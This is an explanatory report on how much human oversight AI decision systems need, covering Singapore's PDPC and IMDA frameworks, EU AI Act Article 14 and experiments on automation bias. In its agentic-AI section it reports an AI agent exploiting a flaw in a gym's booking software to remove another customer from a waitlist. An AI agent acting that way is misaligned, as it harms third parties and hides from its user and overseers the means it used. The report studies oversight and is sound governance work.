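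Developers could avoid much of the conflict by letting users set limits in advance. In the hypothetical companion app, the 400 subscribers who wished they used it less could set it in the afternoon to close at eleven, and it would still enforce that limit at midnight. China requires such time-limit settings only in the mode for minors. For adults, they would serve the preferences people have on reflection, without anyone else having to decide how they should spend their evenings.

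## How does a team decide how much human involvement a system needs?

Under Singapore's Model Framework, the level of human involvement depends mainly on the likelihood and severity of harm. PDPC describes three levels and offers a matrix for choosing among them, but fills it in only for the easy cases.

### In, over and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the software only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The software therefore has to give the doctor enough information to decide, such as which factors it used and how much weight it gave each one.

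With a human over the loop, the software runs by itself while a person monitors it. The person can change its settings as it runs and take over if something goes wrong. For example, a GPS navigation system plans a route that the driver can alter during the trip to avoid congestion.

With humans out of the loop, the software carries out its decisions and nobody can override them. An online shop's product recommender works this way, and an airline's scheduling system that forecasts demand and adjusts the timetable to match might too.

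The boundaries between these three approaches are not always clear. The navigation system offers several routes and the driver picks one, so it could count as human-in-the-loop by PDPC's own definition. ASEAN (2024), the association of Southeast Asian states, reused the three approaches in its regional guide and gave a better example of the middle one, human-over-the-loop: a self-driving car whose driver must keep both hands on the wheel, ready to take over.

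### A matrix with two empty cells

PDPC's matrix has two axes, the probability and the severity of harm to the person or organisation that a decision is about. Each can be low or high, which makes four cells. A footnote adds four further factors:

- whether the harm is physical or intangible
- whether it is reversible
- whether the person can obtain recourse
- whether it is feasible, or even meaningful, for a human to take part

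Consequences that remain after a decision is reversed can change how much human involvement a system needs. For instance, a bank can unblock a wrongly blocked card the same afternoon, but it can't undo a flight the customer missed because of the block.

The only worked example is the online shop with its food recommendations. PDPC rates the severity as low because shoppers still decide what to buy. The probability could be high or low, depending on how good the software is, but it doesn't affect the result because PDPC assigns human-out-of-the-loop to the whole low-severity row. PDPC leaves both high-severity cells empty. In a note under the example, it admits that the case is simple and suggests that companies try the method on harder ones.

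Suppose a pharmacy's software checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and misses one in 50,000. The harm is severe but rare, and the matrix has no entry for it. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a two-page summary, arranges the three approaches along one scale from low to high. The pharmacy can infer from this scale that more danger calls for more human involvement, but not whether a pharmacist should approve every prescription.

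ASEAN fills in more of the matrix, recommending a human in the loop where severity and probability of harm are both high, and minimal intervention where both are low. Its guidance on the mixed cells is confusing because it describes high-risk systems as those with high severity "and/or" high probability of harm. Taken literally, this definition makes three of the four cells high-risk and leaves none for the medium tier. It would also call for tight human control of a shop's recommendation algorithm that often makes poor suggestions, although ASEAN uses recommendation algorithms as its example of leaving humans out of the loop.

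Canada has a firmer rule for its federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sorts decisions into four impact levels. At the two lower levels, where the effects are usually short and reversible, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. Officials find the level by filling in a scored questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

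An official therefore gets an answer where PDPC leaves the choice to the company. But the rule requires a person even where the software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Still, reversibility seems to deserve more than a footnote, since it determines whether anyone can correct a mistake.

### Grab and Suade Labs

Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing, delivery and payments company, uses AI to match drivers with trips. Its model bases matches on the types of trip a driver prefers, where the driver likes to start and end the day, and other driving habits. Grab aims to make better matches and reduce cancellations.

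Grab chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach for two reasons. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, and decided that people could not review that many in the time available without making the service slower and more expensive. It also judged that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. Grab continues to review the model's performance.

The arithmetic supports Grab on the first point. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each allocation, enough for little more than a glance at a map, one minute's allocations would take 50,000 seconds to review, so about 833 reviewers would have to work at once. Keeping 833 seats filled day and night would take roughly 3,500 people on 40-hour weeks.

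However, this rules out only reviewing every allocation. One person could check one in a thousand, which would mean five checks a minute, taking 50 seconds in total. Checking a sample would come too late to stop a bad allocation, but it could reveal that the model keeps making the same kind of mistake.

Suade Labs, whose software helps banks report to regulators, by contrast keeps a human in the loop when the software analyses how regulations affect a bank and suggests how to comply. It does so because interpreting the results takes legal or policy knowledge, and a bank that follows a wrong suggestion could face significant costs.

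However, Suade uses human-over-the-loop to tune the model. It normally accepts more false positives (false alarms) to get fewer false negatives (missed problems). When Suade asked its users, some wanted the reverse, so a person can adjust the balance for them.

One product can therefore need different levels of human involvement for different decisions. Grab also uses AI to detect safety incidents, and its reasons for automating trip allocation would be poor reasons for leaving people out of detecting incidents.

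### Which loan applications should a person review?

A company can have people review only some of a system's decisions, instead of approving all or none of them. The firms in PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* do this in several ways.

HSBC uses a model to score each loan application, but staff make every decision after weighing the score against the applicant's debts, income and credit history.

At Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a Singapore college, staff used to spend 470 hours reading over 4,000 early applications to three of its schools, or about seven minutes each. Software now processes them in two hours and selects candidates for interview, and lecturers read the rest in case it missed someone deserving. The software is only 76% accurate, so it probably misses many. The schools still save 135 hours, or 29%. Reviewing only the rejected applications makes sense here because an interviewer will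 meet everyone the software wrongly selected.

The bank DBS uses software to estimate whether a money-laundering alert is a false alarm. Staff review the uncertain cases and skip the alerts that the software rates as very likely false.

A hypothetical lender with 10,000 applications a day shows what is at stake in the choice. Assume the following:

- The software approves 7,000 applications and refuses 3,000.
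- It makes 500 mistakes: 300 wrong approvals and 200 wrong refusals.
- It marks 2,000 applications as uncertain, of which 800 are refusals. These 2,000 contain 70% of each kind of mistake.
- A review takes six minutes, and reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes they see. This may be generous, because people get used to approving what software suggests.

| What staff review | Applications | Staff hours a day | Wrong approvals caught | Wrong refusals caught |
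|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 120 |
| Refusals only | 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 120 |
| Uncertain cases only | 2,000 | 200 | 126 | 84 |
| Uncertain cases and all refusals | 4,200 | 420 | 126 | 120 |

Reviewing everything would take about 143 people working seven-hour days. Reviewing only uncertain cases would take 29 people, about a fifth as many, and would catch 210 mistakes, or 70% of what the full review catches.

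Full review looks even worse if reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions. If they overturned 2% of them, reviewing every case would create 190 new mistakes and leave a net gain of 110 correct decisions. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would create 33 new mistakes and leave a net gain of 177.

But the cheapest option depends on the software being wrong more often in the cases it marks as uncertain. If its mistakes were spread evenly, the 2,000 uncertain cases would contain only 100 of them, and staff would catch 60, the same as if the lender had picked 2,000 applications at random.

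The cheapest option also misses the 60 people a day whom the software refuses wrongly but with high confidence. Some may have unusual records, such as recent immigrants with no local credit history. Wrong approvals cost the lender money, so it has a stronger commercial reason to catch them than to look for good customers it has turned away. Reviewing all refusals as well would take another 220 hours and catch 36 more wrong refusals, or about six hours for each one. That seems worthwhile for a mortgage, but for a small loan to buy a phone, a free review on request would probably be enough.

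A lender can't fill in such a table until it knows where its software makes mistakes. PDPC's *Volume 2* describes a factory where IBM's engineers first reviewed every prediction the software made about defective batches of hardware, and later only the batches it flagged as high-risk. A lender could likewise review everything for a few weeks, record the mistakes, and then decide what to stop reviewing.

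DBS, Ngee Ann and IBM all call their arrangements human-over-the-loop, although staff at DBS and IBM never look at some of the decisions. The label could describe either the lender's 200-hour option or its 420-hour one, so it can't serve as a design requirement. A team could instead write the requirement as "A person reviews every refusal before the applicant receives it."

Cost will often decide how much human involvement a system gets, especially at small firms. ISEAS (2024), a Singapore think tank, warned that the checks in ASEAN's guide would burden smaller companies disproportionately, and that staff with the right skills may be hard to find.

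### Who bears the harm?

The matrix keeps probability and severity on separate axes, so a rare disaster doesn't look the same as a frequent nuisance. A team loses this distinction if it multiplies the two and compares systems by the result, which statisticians call expected harm. Teams will be tempted to do this, though PDPC does not tell them to. Even a team that keeps the axes separate will usually enter an average for each, which doesn't show who is at risk.

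Suppose a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes 1% of accounts each year, which the bank considers a low probability. That 1% could be the average of a 0.2% risk for nine customers in ten and an 8.2% risk for the tenth, who regularly sends money abroad. Severity varies too, since a frozen account is an annoyance to someone with savings elsewhere but may mean unpaid rent for someone without. The bank could fill in the matrix separately for each group of customers to capture these differences. ASEAN suggests something similar when it asks companies to assess all types of user and give special consideration to vulnerable people.

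Small harms that fall repeatedly on the same person are harder to spot. A driver who makes 20 trips a day might lose 20 cents on each because the software keeps choosing pick-up points slightly too far away. Each allocation looks harmless, but the losses add up to S$4 a day, or S$100 over 25 working days. PDPC's matrix covers one decision about one person at a time, although PDPC acknowledges that some risks appear only at group level, as when many investors follow the same stock recommendations and make the market more volatile.

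PDPC's account gives no evidence that Grab's model treats drivers this way. But drivers would have trouble finding out, because platforms often don't make clear how they allocate trips, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Folk Tradecrafts, Black Boxes and Caches*. Grab says in *Building a Stronger Safety Net for Our Southeast Asian Partners* that it has built an earnings guardrail into its pricing algorithm and that 99% of its partners earn more than the local minimum wage, after costs, "while on a trip". This figure excludes the time drivers spend waiting between trips, which depends partly on how the software allocates trips.

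Lower earnings can also affect safety. Singapore's Ministry of Transport, in *Platform Workers Trilateral Group Releases 10 Recommendations to Safeguard Platform Workers' Livelihoods*, reports that a group including the government and Grab examined concerns that unclear pay and incentive schemes may lead platform workers to work long hours and compromise safety. Le (2026), in *How Platform Labor Laws are Shaping Gig Work in Singapore and Malaysia*, describes two workers who worked more hours after social security contributions reduced their take-home pay. Neither source attributes the longer hours to trip allocation. But if poor allocations cut a driver's income, the driver could also work longer hours, and "little or no harm to life" would be too optimistic.

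The 833 reviewers would not solve this problem, because each allocation they saw would be harmless on its own. One analyst who compared earnings and waiting times across groups of drivers, and had the authority to change the model, could do much more, and this would be human-over-the-loop supervision. Grab was right not to review individual allocations, but its reasons don't justify leaving out supervision of this kind. Its continuing review of the model may already include such supervision, though PDPC describes the review's purpose only as "optimal performance".

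### When nobody can keep up

Unlike PDPC's other factors, feasibility measures how difficult oversight is, not how much people need it. The self-assessment guide ISAGO, also published as the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), recommends considering human-out-of-the-loop where reviewing every recommendation "is not practical". Its examples, such as forecasting an airline's need for spare parts, are fairly harmless, but a bank could use the same advice to justify automatically freezing thousands of accounts. PDPC's own examples of infeasible review are high-speed trading and driverless vehicles, where mistakes can be very serious.

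The guide also allows companies to consider operating costs and customer experience. Callsign, a London company that verifies identities for banks and other clients, says a bank may reduce human involvement because customer feedback is expensive to handle or satisfaction scores are poor. This saves the bank money, but customers are harmed if the software wrongly locks them out.

Companies also have some control over what is feasible, because they choose how fast a system acts and what it may do. A bank that can't review 3,000 account freezes an hour could have the software delay suspicious payments instead, which does less damage and gives staff time to review them. For AI agents, IMDA recommends deciding in advance which steps need a person's approval, according to Computer Weekly. If no such change is possible and the harm is severe, the company should reconsider whether to automate the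 decision. PDPC gives similar advice for cases where ethical use costs too much.

For the most dangerous systems, giving a person the ability to intervene is better than requiring human approval of every decision. PDPC says in paragraph 3.18 that it would be prudent to let a person take control of a safety-critical system, with enough information from the system to make meaningful decisions. Where human control isn't possible, the system should allow a safe shutdown. For example, nobody has to approve each movement of a warehouse robot as long as a worker can stop it. Under ISAGO, companies can also consider having the model flag cases where its confidence is very low, so that a person can review them.

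This largely answers the feasibility objection for machines that can injure people, but less so for other systems. PDPC does not define "safety-critical", and a company could easily decide that the term excludes software that freezes bank accounts or refuses housing support. Stopping a system also does not undo the decisions it has already made. If a system makes 5,000 decisions a minute and its supervisor takes three minutes to notice a fault, 15,000 decisions have already gone through.

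A shutdown must also be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stand still, but a driverless car that stops in the fast lane may cause an accident. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand where it should go if nobody can take the wheel.

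## What must be built so that people can oversee a system, and does oversight work?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand, overrule and stop them. Engineers can build these features and testers can check that they work, but that doesn't ensure that the person overseeing the system will catch its mistakes. In some experiments people missed most of the mistakes, although reviewers have done better where they could check the system's advice quickly.

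### What Article 14 asks for

The 2026 amendments to the Act left Article 14 unchanged. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the first paragraph makes oversight a design requirement. Providers must develop a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A provider therefore can't sell a system that wasn't built for oversight and leave its customers to supervise it.

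Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must still make the system accurate, even with an overseer in place.

Under the third paragraph, the provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, adds that the deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, and suspend the system if a risk or malfunction arises.

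A provider could exploit this arrangement by writing "staff must check every result carefully" in a manual instead of building a screen that makes checking easy. The manual is much cheaper, and the provider could try to justify it by arguing that the screen wasn't technically feasible.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
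- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

The second item requires only that the overseer can "remain aware" of automation bias. This is weaker than VDE's summary, "prevention of automation bias", because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. A banner reading "AI can make mistakes" might satisfy this item. It would hardly satisfy the first paragraph, which calls for effective oversight, but legislators did not specify how many errors an effective overseer should catch.

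### From a capability to a feature on the screen

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that attaches practical measures to each paragraph of Article 14. One of its two invented examples is software that proposes how much aid a family should receive. In a public office that used this software, the five capabilities could become the following features and procedures:

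- **Understanding limits.** The screen tells officials, in ordinary language, how accurate the software's predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. Technicians get the same information in technical terms.
- **Awareness of automation bias.** The provider adds a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately proposes some wrong amounts. An official has to spot each one, mark it as wrong and enter the right range. Officials also take a course that ends with an assessment.
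- **Interpreting the output.** Explanations go from the general to the particular and include counterfactuals, meaning what would have changed the result. A family that the office turns down learns under what conditions it would have qualified.
- **Overruling the system.** An official confirms or changes each amount before the office pays it. The software records both the amount it proposed and the amount the official chose.
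- **Stopping it.** Staff can deactivate the software at once, and the office has a continuity plan, such as processing claims by hand.

The record of both amounts may be the most useful item here, because the office can use it to check how often officials change anything. Without it, nobody could distinguish a careful official from one who confirms everything without checking.

AESIA usually recommends human approval of each action for high-risk systems, and is wary of relying on people to reverse actions afterwards because some harm is hard to undo. In its other example, an insulin pump, a doctor validates each dose that the software proposes. This recommendation is stricter than Article 14, under which oversight measures only have to be proportionate. Approving each dose works when a doctor sets it in advance, but a pump that adjusted insulin every few minutes through the night couldn't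 wait for a doctor to approve each change.

AESIA wrote its guide as a stopgap until a European standard was ready, and named prEN 18229-1 as the draft to watch ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). That draft still covered logging, transparency and human oversight in February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. Part 1 now covers only logging, as iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* page shows. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with all three parts still under development. The German standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A company that has planned around EN 18229-1 for oversight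 should look at prEN 18229-3 instead, and expect changes before it becomes final.

The aim is a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The table of contents from DIN suggests what engineers will have to handle. It lists three categories of measure: review after the event, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover how fast a person has to react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and cases where nobody could intervene in time.

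The draft also has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which is sensible because each needs something different. To disregard a proposed amount of aid, an official needs only another way to decide. Overriding it requires a field for entering a different amount, and reversing it requires a way to recover or top up a payment already made.

### Two people for a face match

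Article 14 has a separate rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas could lead to someone being detained.

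The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more errors when they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it, the figure stays at 40%. Even 16% is optimistic, since a close lookalike may fool both reviewers. Requiring both to confirm a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, the pair will reject almost 10%.

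The draft standard has clauses on using technical controls to prevent the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent. An engineer could satisfy both by hiding each match from everyone except two reviewers until each has entered an answer without seeing the other's.

### AI Verify's nine checks

Singapore's checklist, AI Verify, has nine checks on human agency and oversight. All nine ask for documents, and most concern how a company supervises its own development work:

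- Reviewers are separate from the people who train and deploy the models (10.1.1).
- Staff follow a guided process for documenting models and decisions (10.2.1).
- A data system gives each role the information it needs (10.2.2).
- The company defines the human's role and provides a way to escalate risks and disputes (10.3.1).
- The company considers having the system flag very uncertain cases for a person, and monitors how often people override it (10.3.2).
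- The system detects inputs unlike its training data (10.3.3).
- Several teams review the model's performance and fairness before launch (10.4.1).
- The company re-evaluates the system continuously or at set intervals (10.5.1).
- The company declares where AI complements or replaces a person (10.6.1).

The match with Article 14 is loose:

| Capability in Article 14 | Nearest of the nine checks |
|---|---|
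| Understand limits and monitor | 10.2.1, 10.3.3 and 10.5.1 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | none |
| Interpret the output | 10.4.1, but for teams before launch |
| Override | 10.3.2, which monitors overrides |
| Stop | none |

The missing entry for automation bias is the most serious gap. A company could pass all nine checks and still put an exhausted official in front of a screen with a large green "approve" button. But AI Verify also has some good ideas that Article 14 lacks. It includes independent reviewers, which Article 14 requires only for biometrics, and a warning about unusual inputs, which would help an official decide which cases deserve a closer look. Under a separate reproducibility check (3.4.1), companies also log whether a person accepted or rejected the system's advice, much as AESIA recommends.

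### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the main criticism early, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. Requiring oversight then gives false reassurance. It lets a government defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its results, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

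Experiments can test the first half of this argument, which is a claim about what people can do. The second half is harder to judge, because without an oversight rule an agency might drop a bad algorithm, as Green would hope, or run the same algorithm with nobody watching.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in Italy and Germany to test oversight on people who make such decisions for a living. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

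First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to represent work. To represent borrowing, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

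Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. Those with advice saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

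The professionals followed the generic model as much as others followed the fair one. Neither model had much influence on any single choice. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher overall, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

But this small influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

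Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since most participants would have earned more by always following either model. Participants constantly overruled the software, often in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred, but the software's bias still affected their decisions. Frequent overrides are therefore not reliable evidence that oversight is working.

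One reason may be that no single choice looked wrong and the pattern showed only in the totals. For discrimination, checking the statistics is therefore probably better oversight than checking each decision. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's policy design unit, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

The experiment had low stakes, with average earnings of about four to six euros, and reduced each applicant to six characteristics. Someone who has to work with the new recruit for years might assess applicants more carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most controlled studies in the field for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success.

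### When the advice is plainly wrong

In medicine, researchers can test for individual mistakes because an X-ray or a set of symptoms usually has a correct diagnosis. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of medical error that automation bias can cause. Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow bad advice despite having evidence against it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

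The most striking figures on errors of commission come from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

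| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The review warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, since the researchers simulated the AI. They also made it wrong in 30% of the later cases, an error rate that hospitals would hopefully not accept. But the high error rate should have helped the radiologists by giving them more chances to notice that the AI was making mistakes.

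Newer studies have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made participants far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI. A randomised trial described in the psychologists' review found that physicians tended to follow a language model even when it was wrong.

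AI assistance can also improve human review. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who never responded to a claim, and a reviewer has to check that the claimant's request meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people doing this check with and without an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages in the file. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate over 204 paired comparisons and spent less time on each case. Their confidence rose only slightly, roughly in line with their accuracy. The study compared them with unaided reviewers, so the accuracy gain doesn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

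*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers who have run their own experiment, gives other examples of successful oversight. Drivers have taken control of autonomous cars in dangerous situations, and British child welfare experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice.

The people in these successful cases had better ways to check the system's output than the radiologists in the mammogram study. The driver can see the road, the child welfare expert may know the family, and the court reviewer can open the file at the cited page. The radiologists had only a hard-to-read image and a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently.

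### Why rare errors make review harder

The fewer mistakes a system makes, the less useful its reviewer becomes. Suppose the aid software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a month and gets 100 of them wrong. An official who reviews them all can correct those 100, but can also introduce new errors by overturning any of the 9,900 right decisions.

| Reviewer | Decisions overturned | Wrong ones fixed | Right ones spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
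|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Good but hesitant | 30 | 24 | 6 | 82 |

The hesitant official accepts 99.7% of the software's decisions and overturns only 30, so they could fix at most 30 mistakes even with perfect judgement. They are right in four out of five interventions, which leaves 82 families with the wrong answer, compared with 100 if nobody had looked. At six minutes a case, the office spends 1,000 hours on review to get rid of 18 errors, or about 56 hours for each.

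Review reduces total errors only if more than half of the overturned decisions were wrong. An official who catches 50 of the 100 mistakes must therefore wrongly overturn fewer than 50 of the 9,900 right decisions, or about one in 200. If the software made 1,000 mistakes and the official caught half of them, review would still reduce errors as long as the official wrongly overturned fewer than one in 18 right decisions. So the same official might improve a mediocre system but make an excellent one worse.

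This calculation treats all mistakes as equal. If wrongly refusing a family does much more harm than wrongly paying one, the office could have the official review only refusals and lean towards approval. The office would make some extra wrongful payments, but fewer children would go hungry.

The table also shows why AI Verify's check on overrides isn't enough by itself. The perfect official and the one who picks at random both accept exactly 99% of the software's decisions, so a manager who sees only that figure can't tell them apart.

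### What might make reviewers better

Defenders of oversight can reply that these are failures of design and management, and that an office can train its reviewers, show them which outputs are uncertain, have them decide before they see the system's output, test them with known errors, and measure their performance. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

Experience helps, at least in medicine, where it more than doubled the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation with 20 trainee doctors, found that a higher level of training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 91%. If junior trainees showed this bias in half of the cases, senior trainees would show it in about 8%. With so few participants, the true effect could be much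 smaller. The trainees also worked from written descriptions rather than images.

But this evidence concerns years of professional training. It doesn't show that an afternoon course on automation bias, which is what most offices will buy, has any effect. The experiment in The Parliament Magazine is discouraging, because participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that is usually right, also found it difficult to help them meaningfully.

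Showing uncertainty could help an official spend twenty minutes on a doubtful case and one minute on an easy one, but, as with the lender's uncertain applications, only if the software flags the right cases as uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. The study did not test any reviewers or validate its sorting scores as measures of the model's confidence. An office should check that its own scores measure confidence before using them to sort cases.

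Explanations have a worse record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how the model graded gender and nationality, but its bias still affected their choices. Citations worked better in the court study, perhaps because they send the reviewer to the evidence, while explanations mostly describe the model. If I could choose only one feature for the aid software, I would link each proposed amount to the payslip it is based on.

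An official who has to decide before seeing the software's answer can't just copy it. In the aid office, the screen would stay blank until the official had entered an amount, and would then show both figures. The medical results support this indirectly, since the 223 professionals did better with no advice than with wrong advice. But the results don't show what people do once the software's figure appears, and some may just switch to it. Deciding first also takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so an office might require it in only one case in twenty. Independent judgements may still be unfair, since the professionals who decided without AI had biases of their own.

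Adding cases with known errors is the best way to distinguish the perfect official from the random one. Suppose an official reviews 200 cases a day, and each day the office adds four invented families for whom the software proposes a clearly wrong result. An official who catches 48 of the 80 errors over 20 working days has a catch rate of 60%, give or take about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out 30%.

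AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in a test environment, because in a live system they could become real ones. That is clearly right for insulin. Aid payments could be tested in the live system if the office had the software discard every invented case before any money is paid. Officials who don't know which cases are fake will also behave more naturally than they would in an announced test.

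It is less certain whether seeding also keeps people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checking an AI agent's work fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of one training session with planted errors would wear off quickly.

An office can't know whether any of the other remedies work unless it measures reviewers' performance, though measuring performance doesn't automatically improve it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could become the closest equivalent to the mandatory tests that the researchers in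 The Parliament Magazine want.

How an office measures performance also affects oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm an official's career "under a throughput metric". If officials must clear 80 cases a day and need half an hour to justify each disagreement with the software, they will soon learn to accept its output to meet their target.

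## What does human-centric design require of AI agents?

An AI agent plans and carries out several steps, such as changing a database or making a payment, so there is often no single decision for a person to review. Designers instead have to decide in advance what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. Singapore's IMDA published guidance on this, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 in May.

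### Why reviewing one decision is not enough

A hypothetical online shop's refund agent shows the difficulty of having staff approve every action. For each request, the agent reads the complaint, finds the order, checks the courier's record, looks up the refund policy, works out the amount, pays it and emails the customer. At 1,000 requests a day, the agent takes 7,000 actions. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 58 hours of staff time a day, and the agent would spend most of its time waiting. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", and warns that constant approvals lead to alert fatigue and automation bias.

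Staff who review only the payment would miss earlier mistakes. If the agent opened a different Ms Tan's order at the second step, "Pay S$40 to Ms Tan" would still look fine to a reviewer who can't see that step. If each of the seven actions is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all seven are right in only 93% of requests.

An agent can also get the right result in a way that nobody would have approved. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a flaw in the gym's software. The agent used the flaw to take another customer off the waitlist, but a user who saw only the confirmed booking would have had no reason to object.

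Under IMDA's framework, companies should limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, build technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. These four parts were already in the January version, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 kept them and added detail based on feedback from more than 60 companies.

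### Action-space and autonomy

The first part is mostly about two properties a designer can set. One is action-space, the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. An agent may be confined to a sealed test environment, or it may have access to the company's own systems or to outside ones. It may be able only to read data, or also to change it. Agents that operate a browser and keyboard the way a person does have an especially large action-space, because they can do almost anything a person can do on a computer.

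Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. It depends on the instructions, which can range from a fixed procedure to "use your judgement", and on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
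- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example before it deletes a database or pays more than a set amount.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

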